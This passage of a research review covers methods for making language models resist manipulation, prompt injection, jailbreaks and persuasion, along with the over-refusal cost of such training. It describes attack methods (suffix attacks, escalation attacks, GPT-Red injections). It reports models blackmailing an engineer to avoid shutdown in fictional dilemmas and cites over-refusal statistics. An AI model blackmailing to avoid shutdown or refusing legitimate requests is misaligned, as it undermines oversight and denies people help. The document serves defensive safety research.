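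A user can imitate an instruction but can't reattach deleted weights. In three experiments where inoculation prompting left hidden triggers, the researchers tried prompts that contradicted the inoculation prompt, copied its structure or shared its keywords. They found no new triggers created by the basic adapter method. They also had an automated auditor hold 20 ten-turn conversations with each model, then tried the user messages that caused the most harm on all the models. These messages did not make the adapter-trained models significantly more misaligned than the original model. This test replayed individual messages, so it is weaker evidence about harm that depends on a whole conversation.

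Adapters can also suppress behaviours that an instruction cannot reliably produce. In one experiment, a base model was trained on replies that were both sycophantic and in capital letters. Inoculation prompting failed because base models follow instructions poorly. Only the adapter methods suppressed the sycophancy, and they did so partly.

However, the basic method kept less of the useful behaviour than inoculation prompting did. Two variants that learn when to weaken the first adapter kept more of the useful behaviour, but they suppressed the bad behaviour less and left more triggers. The averages over nine experiments favoured the adapter methods, but the confidence intervals were so wide that the size of the advantage is unclear. The training replies also still show the bad behaviour, so the model gets no practice in answering a manipulative user.

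### Preventative steering

Preventative steering changes the model's internal activity during training. Researchers record a model's average activity on replies that show a trait and on replies that show its opposite, and subtract one from the other to get a vector $v$. During training, they add it to the activity $h$ at one layer:

$$\tilde h=h+\epsilon v$$

The number $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the push toward the trait, and the vector is removed after training. The obvious explanation for why this push would prevent the trait is the same as for inoculation prompting. The push would already account for the trait, leaving the model less to learn.

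Grant and colleagues found that this explanation fits inoculation prompting better than steering. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on replies written to express an "evil" persona and adjusted each method so that the model learned a harmless habit, writing in capitals, about half as much as it would otherwise. At these settings, the evil score fell from 91.9 without protection to 31.5 with inoculation prompting and 37.5 with steering. The model's average loss when predicting the evil replies was 3.70 without protection. Inoculation prompting lowered it to 3.36, so it did make the replies less surprising, but steering raised it to 3.97.

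Steering seems to push the model past the level of evil in the data, so training pulls it back. Grant and colleagues found that the first training steps would move the model's activity toward the trait without protection, in a nearly neutral direction with inoculation prompts, and away from the trait with steering. After training, the steered model's own activity was further from the trait than the original model's. Removing the part of the training signal that lay along the trait's direction weakened the protection but didn't eliminate it, so this pull away from the trait explains only part of the protection.

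The difference matters when a model already has a bad trait. Grant and colleagues took a model already trained to be evil and trained it further on evil replies. With steering, its score was 61.0 points lower than with unprotected training. With inoculation prompts drawn at random from a set of three, it was only 0.7 points lower. A single fixed prompt did somewhat better in a milder version of the test, but still much worse than steering.

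If the same held for sycophancy, steering might make an already sycophantic model less agreeable, which inoculation prompting mostly could not do. But moving all of a model's replies along a single direction could easily change how often it agrees without making it better at telling when it should.

### Model immunization

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, propose a method closer to what McGuire did with people. They fine-tune a model on false claims, each marked as false and paired with a correction, much like refutational preemption. They recommend that these pairs make up 5–10% of the training tokens and that the rest be truthful material.

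For their main experiment, they mixed 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science with 30,609 truthful question-and-answer pairs. The claims made up 5% of the examples, though not necessarily of the tokens. Across four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, average accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. The share of 200 new false claims that the models rejected rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by only half a point.

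They also varied the dose for Mistral-7B:

| Share of false claims | TruthfulQA accuracy | New false claims rejected | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

Most of the benefit came from the first 5%, while the largest dose lowered the general knowledge score by 3.2 points. A model trained only on health claims rejected 84.2% of new health claims, 68.5% of science claims and 61.8% of political claims. So some of the protection seems to extend to other topics, although the original model already rejected some claims of each kind.

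The rejection test used only false claims, so the gain could come from general suspicion, as it could for players of Bad News. The TruthfulQA result does little to rule this out, because that benchmark is also built around falsehoods. A test with surprising but true claims would be more informative.

The experiment also contained no persuasion, so it does not show whether the protection would last through a long disagreement like those in *SPINE*. Training to resist persuasion addresses that problem more directly because it includes both false claims and pressure from the user.

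### When a warning does not stop a model from learning a falsehood

Another study found that a model can absorb a claim from text that explicitly calls it false. Kyle Orland reported the results for Ars Technica in *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* (2026). One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the Olympic 100 metres in 2024. Models trained on documents that denied this still predicted that Sheeran would beat an amateur runner by a huge margin. Adding specific corrections, such as the name of the real winner, lowered the rate of belief, but it still averaged 39.9% across six claims. The researchers call this effect "negation neglect", and they also found it with documents meant to warn models against certain kinds of behaviour.

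Raza and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite, but the two designs differ in what the model learns to write. Training on documents usually teaches a model to predict every word, including the false claim. In chat fine-tuning, developers often train the model only on the reply. If Raza and colleagues did the same, their models were trained to write only the corrections, not the false claims.

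The account of inoculation prompting suggests why a warning might not be enough. An instruction protects a model by making the bad text that follows easier to predict. A general warning that a document is false doesn't make it easier to predict that the document will name Sheeran as the winner. In the earlier formula, $T_s$ would be close to $T_0$, and the model would still have almost everything to learn. An easy test of this explanation would be to measure how much each warning changes the probability of the false claim before training.

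Repetition may matter too. Raza and colleagues used many different claims, whereas researchers who implant a false belief often repeat one claim in thousands of documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used 40,000 documents for each false fact, without warnings. Llama 3.3 70B usually kept the resulting beliefs through four turns of argument with another model. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. Many of the claims Raza and colleagues used are well-known falsehoods that a model may already have seen debunked, which should make them easier to reject.

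The tests also measure different things. Raza and colleagues checked whether a model rejected a false claim it was shown, while the question about racing Sheeran required the model to use a fact that nobody had stated. The same model can get different results on the two tests. For example, one of Slocum and colleagues' models learned a false law of gravity and used it to solve physics problems, yet it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An immunised model might likewise reject a claim when a user asserts it but still rely on it in other answers. Researchers could check this by training one model on documents that present false claims with warnings and another on the same claims paired with corrections, then asking both models direct and indirect questions.

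## Does practice on weak attempts protect against strong or unfamiliar ones?

McGuire gave students brief counterarguments that were weak enough to answer. A manipulation attempt on a model can also be weak because it seldom succeeds, because a less capable model wrote it, or because it makes its whole request in one message. Researchers have tested all four kinds of weak practice, mostly with attacks meant to get past a model's refusals.

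| What makes the practice weak | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Suffixes of 5–50 tokens | Suffixes of 5–120 tokens |
| Low success rate | The less successful half of GPT-Red's prompt injections | The more successful half |
| A weaker attacker | Attacks or dialogues written by small models | Standard jailbreaks, or persuasion of a much larger model |
| A single message | 400 single requests | Seven multi-turn attacks |

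### Shorter attempts

The mathematical case for practice on weak attacks comes from suffix attacks, in which a search algorithm adds a string of tokens to a harmful request. The string often looks like nonsense, but it is chosen to make a harmful reply more likely. Longer suffixes tend to be more effective and take longer to find. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), training the model Vicuna-7B took 20.4 hours with 50-token suffixes and 13.8 hours with 20-token ones.

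They proved a theorem about a much simpler system, a one-layer linear transformer that solves regression problems. Its prompt contains $N$ worked examples with $d$ input features each, followed by more examples that an attacker has altered by a limited amount. If training uses $M_{\mathrm{train}}$ altered examples and the test uses $M_{\mathrm{test}}$, the model's squared error is at most of the order of

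$$d+\frac{d^2}{N}+N^2\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\mathrm{test}}}}{M_{\mathrm{train}}}\right)^4$$

Only the last term depends on the attack. The attacker's greatest effect on the squared error grows as $M_{\mathrm{test}}^2$. Training teaches the model to give its prompt less weight, which reduces that effect by a factor proportional to $M_{\mathrm{train}}^4$, so training on attacks of length about $\sqrt{M}$ can be enough to protect against attacks of length $M$.

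With a training length of 20 and a test length of 400, the ratio in brackets is $\sqrt{400}/20=1$. At a test length of 1,600 it is 2, and the last term becomes 16 times as large. Doubling the training length to 40 brings the ratio back to 1.

The experiments used real language models but much shorter suffixes, so 400 and 1,600 only illustrate the formula. They covered the same ratios, since training on 5 tokens and testing on 100 also gives a ratio of 2. When the same search algorithm produced the training and test suffixes, attack success rose with the ratio in all five models, with correlations above 0.7. With other algorithms, the relationship held for some models and disappeared for others, partly because training had already reduced the success of two of the attacks to almost zero. Training on 20 tokens cut the success of suffix attacks of up to 120 tokens by at least 30%.

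The theorem is weaker support than it seems, because its bound limits the damage from an attack without showing that the trained model is still useful. A model that ignored its prompt and always predicted zero would have an error below the bound, just as a model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero.

The theorem covers an attacker who makes many small changes of one kind, all before the model answers. A persistent user can also read each reply, switch from argument to flattery, and use the model's own concessions. Each turn gives the model another chance to fail. The theorem therefore doesn't show that five turns of practice protect a model for 25 turns, the length of the conversations in *SPINE*. A proper test would train on short conversations and measure flip rates in much longer ones.

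### Attempts that seldom succeed

OpenAI's training of GPT-5.6 comes closest to McGuire's weakened dose. Wallace and colleagues tried each of GPT-Red's prompt injections several times against a defender model and ranked them by how often they succeeded. They trained GPT-5.6 on the less successful half and kept the rest for testing.

They also held out one dataset from each area of use, such as web search, and all of the agentic coding datasets, in which a model works on software using tools. These datasets test whether resistance extends to unfamiliar tasks, while the top half tests whether it extends from weak attacks to strong ones.

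GPT-5.6's resistance rates of about 50% to 89% combine results for the strong attacks and the unfamiliar tasks, so they do not measure how well practice on weak attacks worked against strong ones alone. Still, they suggest that a model can learn a good deal of resistance without seeing the most successful attacks.

To find out whether weak attacks are as useful for training as strong ones, researchers would need to train copies of the same model on the weak half of the attacks, the strong half and a random half, then test each copy on new strong attacks. The weak and strong halves also came from the same attacker, so they may rely on similar tricks. An attack's strength also depends on the defender, since attacks that worked on one of OpenAI's defenders often failed on others.

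In another test, GPT-Red wrote new injections for GPT-5.6 and could try drafts on it first. Fewer than 4% succeeded on average. This test is better evidence than one using recorded attacks, because the attacker could respond to the trained model. However, GPT-5.6 had practised against attacks from the same source.

### Attempts from a weaker attacker

Co-training gives some evidence against weak practice. In AdvGRPO, which trains an attacker and a defender in alternation, Bullwinkel and colleagues used attackers with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters against the same 7-billion-parameter defender. They also ran a version in which the attacker started without its usual period of training alone. The table shows the success rates of four sets of test attacks:

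| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% |
| 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% |
| 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% |
| Full method, average of three runs | 4.9% | 21.8% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| No head start, average of three runs | 7.1% | 32.1% | 29.4% | 3.1% |

On all four sets, the larger attacker produced a safer defender, and removing the head start made the defender less safe. But results without the head start varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points on WildJailbreak, so three runs are too few to measure the effect well.

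Training against the stronger 14B attacker may also have made the defender more likely to refuse without making it better at telling attacks from harmless requests than training against the 7B one. The defender trained against the 14B attacker answered fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless requests. Its $d'$, a measure of how well it distinguishes attacks from harmless requests, rose from about 1.3 before training to 2.0, compared with 2.2 for the defender trained against the 7B attacker.

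The head start probably helps because a defender that beats a weak attacker almost every time has little left to learn. Suppose a training method compares eight attempts at the same goal, each of which succeeds or fails. The defender learns nothing from a group in which all eight attempts end the same way. That happens in about 85% of groups if the attacker succeeds 2% of the time, but in less than 1% if it succeeds half the time.

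An attacker that succeeds 98% of the time is as uninformative as one that succeeds 2% of the time. For this kind of reinforcement learning, the best practice attempts are therefore ones that the current model resists only some of the time. An attempt of the right strength early in training will be too weak later.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had more success with weak models. Training on dialogues between two small models was enough to make their 70-billion-parameter model much harder to mislead. The large model also stopped changing its answers when someone merely asked whether it was sure.

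The training methods may account for the difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues' defender learns from attacks that expose its own weaknesses, and a poor attacker may not find those weaknesses. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues supplied the preferred reply in each training pair, so the large model could learn even when the small models failed to defeat it. Even a clumsy argument lets the large model practise comparing how plausible two answers are. It is less clear how the large model would do against a persuader more capable than itself, since its debate opponent was much smaller.

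### Single messages as practice for conversations

Training on single requests has often protected models poorly in conversations, as it did with the Llama model hardened with circuit breakers. *TRACE*, an October 2026 paper, shows that the amount of protection depends heavily on how a model learns from those requests. Its method used 400 harmful requests, each paired with a safe reply and a rejected one, and included no multi-turn conversations. The researchers trained five models this way and tested them with seven multi-turn attacks, five of which adapted to the model's replies.

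The table gives the average success rate of the seven attacks for four of the models. The rival methods used the same 400 requests.

| Model | Before training | Best rival method | *TRACE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 62.3% | 53.1% | 26.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% | 58.9% | 27.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 56.4% | 49.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 47.1% | 54.7% | 34.4% |

Ordinary single-turn training sometimes made models easier to attack. Standard DPO raised the success rate of Crescendo against Llama from 56.0% to 64.7%, and all the rival methods raised the average success rate of attacks on Qwen-3.6-27B. A developer who tested only single requests could miss this. On Llama, for example, DPO reduced the success rate of one single-turn attack from 18.6% to 15.4%.

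The new method differs from standard DPO in deciding which words of a reply matter most. For each token $j$ of the safe reply, it compares the probabilities given by the original model and by a copy that has lost its tendency to refuse. The difference in log-probability is $r_j$. The method then adds a discounted share of the later differences:

$$G_j=r_j+\lambda G_{j+1}$$

Suppose a refusal begins "I cannot", with $r=1.2$ for "I" and $r=2$ for "cannot". With $\lambda=0.5$, and leaving out the words that follow, the totals are 2.2 for "I" and 2 for "cannot". "I" now counts for more than "cannot" because it leads to the refusal. For the rejected reply, the method selects the tokens whose probability has risen most relative to the original model, and is meant to make both those tokens and their probable substitutes less likely.

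The look-ahead matters a good deal. The average attack success rate on Llama was 27.1% with the chosen $\lambda$, 43.6% with $\lambda=0$, and 40.3% with $\lambda=0.9$. These comparisons used the same seven attacks as the main results, so the chosen settings may suit those attacks better than others. However, the remaining models also improved with similar settings, which suggests that this fit does not fully explain the improvement.

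The paper also derives conditions for transfer from single requests to conversations. Let $R$ be the expected number of unsafe replies from the trained model. Let $B$ be the probability that the original model would give to unsafe tokens, added up over the contexts the trained model meets. Then

$$R\le\left[1-\rho\left(1-e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta}\right)\right]B+L$$

A share $\rho$ of $B$ is in contexts that match a training example. Training reduces the unsafe probability at that example by a factor of at least $e^\Delta$, and $\varepsilon$ limits how far a conversation can differ from its matching example. The term $L$ includes any increase in unsafe probability elsewhere.

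Suppose training covers 80% of the risk and cuts that portion about twentyfold in the training examples, so that $\rho=0.8$ and $\Delta=3$. If conversations stay close to the examples, with $\varepsilon=0.5$, the bound is about 31% of $B$ plus $L$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1.5, the term in brackets is 1 and the bound gives no reduction. Single-turn practice should therefore carry over when a conversation ends in a situation much like one in the training data, and fail when the conversation changes what the request looks like to the model. The bound does not guarantee improvement over the original model, because that model's conversations might take a different course.

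X-Teaming, a strong conversational attack, still succeeded after the training 76.7% of the time against Qwen-3.5-9B and 54.0% on average across the five models. The training also made Llama refuse more harmless requests, so some of Llama's resistance may come from a general tendency to refuse.

Training on multi-turn attacks can also protect against single-turn ones. Yan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on multi-turn attacks but no single-turn ones, and the success rate of a single-turn attack that used several languages fell from 80.0% to 42.5%.

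### Unfamiliar attempts

An attempt can be unfamiliar without being especially strong. Fu and colleagues trained their models only against suffixes, but the models also became more resistant to PAIR, an attack that does not use suffixes. PAIR's success rate against Vicuna-7B fell from 84% to 53% after training on 5-token suffixes. Longer suffixes added little protection, and the rate was 55% after training on 50-token suffixes. The protection against PAIR may therefore have come from extra practice at refusing harmful requests rather than from anything the model learned about suffixes.

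An August 2026 paper, also called *TRACE*, tries to make resistance more general by teaching a model to look for manipulation before each reply. This resembles the technique-based inoculation used with people. The model looks for 11 signs of manipulation, such as false claims of authority and gradual escalation. It then makes the best case for an innocent reading of the conversation and for a hostile one, scores both, and decides whether to answer fully, answer cautiously or decline.

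The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on conversations from five attack methods and tested it on those five and two others. The attacks' average success rate fell from 74.9% to 14.5%, compared with 31.4% for the best rival defence. Most of the attacks in that average used methods from the training data, although the harmful goals were new. Considering both readings could help a model distinguish manipulation from an honest discussion of a sensitive subject. But a model that learned only to spot the 11 signs might miss a tactic that shows none of them.

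Wallace and colleagues warn more generally that models trained on limited sets of attacks can overfit to those attacks' patterns and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of unfamiliarity. They tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on about 10,000 examples of the model behaving well in situations that closely resembled the test reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the replies in similar examples also discussed the model's values and the reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data.

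They then trained the model on conversations in which the user faced a dilemma and asked for advice. This matched the best result with 3 million tokens of training text instead of 85 million, even though the model was giving advice instead of acting. It also improved results on a separate automated audit of a wider range of behaviour. Training on cases close to the test had not reduced misaligned behaviour on such audits.

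Good reasons seem to have been essential. Without the step in which Claude revised its advice to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%. But reasons alone may not explain the audit result, because the advice conversations also presented different situations, and the larger set of near-test examples in the audit comparison appears to have included reasoned replies too. The result supports changing both the explanation and the setting.

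These experiments are indirect evidence about gradual manipulation because no user in them was trying to wear the model down. A similar approach would train a model on conversations in which users say that someone is leading them, step by step, toward something they would normally reject, and ask what to do. The model would have to explain why the next step differs from the earlier ones. Researchers could then test it with users who apply the same kind of pressure to the model itself.

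Small changes to the setting also helped. When Kutasov and colleagues added more varied instructions and descriptions of unneeded tools to ordinary conversations containing harmful requests, behaviour in the fictional dilemmas improved faster during training. Practice against manipulation could vary the setting in the same way, for example by placing some attempts in the middle of a coding task.

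### Does resistance survive later training?

Developers often train a model further after its safety training, and even a little harmless data can weaken its resistance to attacks. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), two versions of Llama 3 with added safety training at first gave no harmful replies to the test attacks. After each was trained on 100 ordinary instruction-following examples, the attacks succeeded 59.6% of the time against one version and 85.7% against the other. Qwen2.5 showed the same trend. Two other abilities the models had recently acquired declined much less.

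More safety training can limit how much protection a model loses in later fine-tuning. In *LoX* (2025), the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 33% for a model trained on 22,500 safety examples and 15% for one trained on 65,600.

Models trained to refuse even when their reply already has a harmful opening can also lose that ability easily. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 trained this way, and ordinary fine-tuning quickly removed the ability. After 1,000 steps of the same fine-tuning, a detector that read the model's internal activity still led to refusals more than 99% of the time. The model had apparently kept the information needed to recognise harm but no longer used it to refuse.

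A booster would mix some of the original safety examples into the later training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) did this with as few as 30 examples. One of its models had learned during pretraining to pause regularly and reflect on safety. That model's attack success rate stayed near zero after harmless fine-tuning and low after fine-tuning intended to remove its safeguards. After the same attempt at removal, the rates for two other models rose above 75% even though they had received their own booster examples, so the booster alone was not enough to protect against deliberate removal. The comparison somewhat favours the reflecting model, because only that model also used a different chat format after fine-tuning to reduce forgetting.

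Kutasov and colleagues' improvements grew during later reinforcement learning. But that training also aimed to make the model harmless, so it was a much easier test than training on unrelated tasks. In another project, AI agents proposed ways to correct alignment failures, but Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

These experiments mostly test refusals of harmful requests, and resistance to a persistent user could be more or less fragile than refusal. Later training on agreeable replies might weaken that resistance even if the model still refused direct harmful requests. To detect this, developers would need to repeat the multi-turn tests after each round of training and measure how the model responds to both misleading and corrective persuasion.

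## How much legitimate help does the training cost?

Honest users often move from general questions to specific ones, just as an attacker does. A novelist may ask about the history of poisoning, then about which symptoms a doctor would notice. A nurse asks how a class of painkillers works, then what dose is dangerous for a patient with kidney disease. A security trainer asks how phishing emails work, then asks for a sample to use in an exercise for office staff. A model that has learned to treat this narrowing as a warning sign will refuse all three when they reach the question they most need answered.

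Users also change their minds for good reasons. Someone who asked for gentle comments on a draft may want harsh ones after reading them, and a model that kept giving gentle comments would be no use. So a model needs some way to decide which changed requests to follow.

### The instruction hierarchy

Part of the answer is an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of text in a conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of how the company wants its models to behave, puts a few fixed rules at the top, followed by system messages from OpenAI, messages from the developer of an application, and messages from the user. A later message overrides an earlier one at the same level, so users can normally change their requests. Web pages, other tool results and the model's own earlier replies have no authority by default. So if a tutoring model wrongly writes the opening of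 an essay, that gives it no added reason to write the rest.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let $S_0$ be the set of all possible responses and $A_i$ the set that source $i$ allows, counting from the highest rank down. The set still open to the model after source $i$ is then

$$S_i=S_{i-1}\cap A_i,\quad\text{or}\quad S_i=S_{i-1}\ \text{ if that overlap is empty}$$

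Suppose the tutoring model's ban on graded work comes from its developer. If the pupil switches from the French Revolution to the Russian one, the model follows the pupil, because many responses on the new topic comply with the ban. The model ignores a demand for a finished essay because no response could satisfy both the pupil and the ban.

The hierarchy is much less help with borderline requests. It can't be used to determine whether a sample opening paragraph counts as graded work, because that depends on what the developer meant. It gives all the user's messages in an escalation attack the same rank, and it ranks a nurse no higher than someone pretending to be one. It also ranks only instructions, so a user's authority over the task does not make a false claim true, such as the claim that Mercury is the hottest planet.

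Training a model to follow the hierarchy can cause over-refusal, because the model may learn to refuse whenever a password comes up. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues therefore included tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden and a refusal counts as a failure. In one, the model's instructions give it a password and say that the password isn't confidential. After training, GPT-5-Mini resisted 88.2% of attacks by human testers who adapted to it, up from 63.8%. Its score on held-out over-refusal tasks of the same kind rose from 79% to 100%, and its score on a set from another source fell from 91% to 90%. However, the model also got worse in two ways that counting refusals would miss. Its win rate against an older model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of how well users like its style also fell.

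### How researchers test over-refusal

The best-known test, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extended it to 12 types of prompt. In one, the user asks how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights, and the matching unsafe prompt replaces the lights with a person. In others, the user asks about historical massacres or the private details of fictional characters. OKTest is a similar set of hand-written safe questions.

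On WildJailbreak's harmless requests that imitate attacks, co-trained defenders' compliance fell by one to ten points. At least one of those results may understate the loss, because Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their defender on plainly worded harmless requests from the same collection.

Results also depend on how researchers count partial refusals, such as replies that decline and then answer anyway. On Yuan and colleagues' safe prompts, Llama 3.3 fully refused 2.0% and partly refused another 3.4%. Its over-refusal rate is therefore either 2.0% or 5.4%.

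These tests are also getting too easy. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and found the classic over-refusal sets close to saturated. A good score on them is now weak evidence of how a model would treat the nurse.

### Do any tests use long honest conversations?

Training against escalation attacks will probably reduce legitimate help most in honest conversations that also escalate. Single-prompt tests can't measure this loss, but several recent tests come close to measuring it.

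Yuan and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios, such as a debate for an ethics course, with 20 prompts each that are safe in that setting. On average, DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with more than 60% of the prompts, while Qwen2-VL refused around 70%. The prompts within a scenario are independent of each other, so the conversations don't escalate. The procedure may also exaggerate how often models refuse legitimate requests, because after the first turn the model received only the new prompt and up to four of its own recent replies. Many of the prompts would be unsafe without the scenario, so some refusals may have been reasonable given the model's input.

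Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, simulated 5,970 conversations in which an honest user opens with a harmful-looking request. For each request, they listed the harmless information the user needed, about 18 items on average, and counted how many the model supplied. The first replies of 14 models covered 10.5–37.6% of the list. When the user explained the purpose in later turns, coverage over the whole conversation rose to 37.0–75.2%. This is a good measure of whether a model can recover from a mistaken refusal, but the alarming request comes first and the reassurance later, which is the reverse of an escalation.

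*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested several whole-conversation detectors on about 1,000 real chats with 2 to 16 user turns, after setting each detector to catch 90% of the attacks in a separate benchmark. The false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 20%, depending on the detector and its calibration. But the researchers had first removed chats containing known unsafe keywords, which probably excluded many chats from novelists and security trainers.

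One training set does include harmless conversations that escalate. For the August 2026 paper *TRACE*, researchers took 600 harmless requests on sensitive subjects and wrote up to three earlier turns escalating toward each one, to teach a model when to keep helping. However, they measured over-refusal with single prompts from XSTest and PHTest, a similar machine-written set. The model fully complied with 93.0% of the PHTest prompts, compared with 93.2% before training. It almost never reported signs of manipulation in ordinary multi-turn conversations, but these covered everyday subjects, so they don't show how it would respond to an honest user whose requests escalate.

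None of these tests measures how often a model trained against escalation refuses honest users who escalate. To find out, researchers could write honest conversations that escalate and run each one twice, once in its natural order and once with the earlier turns shuffled. If the model refused the last request more often in the natural order, it would be reacting to the escalation, not just the subject. They should also count refusals in the early turns, where an over-trained model might already stop helping.

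### How X-Boundary protects borderline requests

X-Boundary (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a training method that tries to reduce over-refusal by changing how a model represents borderline requests. The paper gives the example of a user who asks how methamphetamine harms the body. The question is safe, but the model's internal representation of it is close to those of harmful requests. Training methods that disrupt harmful representations, such as circuit breakers, therefore disrupt this one too.

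The method needs three kinds of example. A harmful example $x^h$ is a forbidden request with a harmful answer, a borderline example $x^b$ is a safe but sensitive request with a helpful answer, and a refusal example $x^r$ is a forbidden request with a refusal. Let $R_0(x)$ be the original model's representation of an example and $R_\theta(x)$ the representation in the model being trained. Three losses, each averaged over its examples, then pull on the model:

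$$\mathcal{L}_e=\max\left(0,\cos\left(R_\theta(x^h),R_0(x^h)\right)\right)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_s=\max\left(0,\cos\left(R_\theta(x^r),R_0(x^b)\right)\right)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_r=\left\|R_\theta(x)-R_0(x)\right\|$$

The cosine is 1 when two representations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The erase loss $\mathcal{L}_e$ turns harmful representations away from their old direction, so that the model can no longer continue the harmful answer. The retain loss $\mathcal{L}_r$ keeps the representations of ordinary, borderline and refusal examples where they were.

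The separation loss $\mathcal{L}_s$ is the new part. Erased harmful representations mostly end up near those of refusals, so the method pushes the representations of refusals away from those of borderline requests. This conflicts somewhat with the retain loss, which holds refusals in place. The total loss is a weighted sum of the three losses, and the weights change during training. For Llama-3-8B, the weight of the retain loss rises from 0 to 6 over 180 steps, while the other two weights fall from 10 to 4, so training starts by moving representations and gradually shifts toward preserving them.

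The table compares X-Boundary with four other methods on Llama-3-8B. Gradient ascent trains the model to make harmful answers less likely. The last column gives $d'$, calculated from the ActorAttack and PHTest results.

| Training | ActorAttack succeeds | Crescendo succeeds | OKTest refused | PHTest refused | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 34.0% | 9.0% | 13.7% | 0.88 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.5% | 8.0% | 42.3% | 57.3% | 0.67 |
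| DPO | 17.5% | 14.0% | 28.3% | 41.0% | 1.16 |
| Gradient ascent | 38.5% | 12.0% | 15.0% | 35.3% | 0.67 |
| Circuit breakers | 16.5% | 10.0% | 27.7% | 52.0% | 0.92 |
| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 28.7% | 1.54 |

Supervised fine-tuning cut ActorAttack's success by two thirds, but $d'$, which measures how well the model tells attacks from harmless requests, fell. By this estimate, the model just refused more of both. Circuit breakers did little better. X-Boundary resisted attacks as well as circuit breakers did, while wrongly refusing about half as many harmless requests. The values of $d'$ are rough because the attacks are conversations and the harmless requests are single prompts.

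Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, X-Boundary lowered ActorAttack's success rate by more than 40 percentage points. Refusals on OKTest rose by at most 5 points, and for Qwen2.5-7B they fell from 19.3% to 16.7%. The OKTest results were the most favorable, however. On PHTest, refusals rose by 9 to 15 points in the same three models, and on Llama-3-8B they doubled. They rose less on the larger Qwen2.5-14B, from 4.0% to 8.3%.

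The other methods also damaged abilities unrelated to safety. Supervised fine-tuning lowered Mistral-7B's score on a programming test from 34.8% to 27.4%, whereas the score rose slightly after X-Boundary.

The attack results probably overstate how well the defence works. ActorAttack's messages were written in advance, and part of the training data came from the same attack. In Ma and colleagues' comparison of defences, X-Boundary also protected Qwen3-8B much less well than it protected a Llama model.

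### Counting refusals against prevented attacks

Whether a few percentage points of over-refusal are worth accepting depends on how rare manipulation is. Suppose, in this hypothetical example with invented figures, that a model has a million conversations and 1,000 of them (0.1%) are manipulative. Training cuts attack success from 50% to 10% and raises refusals of honest users by two percentage points.

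| | Conversations | Change in rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 1,000 | Success falls by 40 points | 400 successes prevented |
| Honest | 999,000 | Refusals rise by 2 points | 19,980 more wrongful refusals |

The training causes about 50 wrongful refusals for every successful manipulation it prevents. This is worthwhile only if one successful manipulation does more harm than 50 wrongful refusals. That might be true when the model is manipulated into helping with a weapon, but hardly when it is manipulated into agreeing that Mercury is the hottest planet. If about 4.8% of conversations were manipulative, the training would prevent as many successful manipulations as it causes wrongful refusals.

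Developers can't put a benchmark result directly into this sum, because every prompt in OKTest and PHTest is borderline and most real conversations are not even close. Suppose that only 1% of the honest conversations are borderline and that refusals among those rise by 15 percentage points, as they did for Llama-3-8B on PHTest. The million conversations would then contain about 1,500 extra refusals, or fewer than four for each prevented success. Nearly all of them would affect people like the nurse and the novelist, so a small average increase in refusals can hide a large one for a few professions.

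### What partial answers change

A model can give partial help, such as explaining what an overdose looks like and when to call for help without explaining how to cause one. The August *TRACE* method has a middle level for this. When a conversation seems to be heading toward harm but the current request is still answerable, the model should give general information and leave out operational detail. An outright refusal at such a turn earns the lowest reward.

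Suppose that, in the first version of the example, the model gives partial answers instead of refusing, and each one meets half of an honest user's need. The 19,980 refusals then do as much harm to honest users as 9,990 full ones. But manipulators get partial answers too. If each of the 900 attempts that the model resists does 5% of the harm of a full success, together they equal 45 successes, so the training prevents the equivalent of 355 successes instead of 400. Honest users then bear the equivalent of about 28 refusals per prevented success, down from about 50. This leaves out honest users whom the model refused even before the training, who would also benefit from partial answers.

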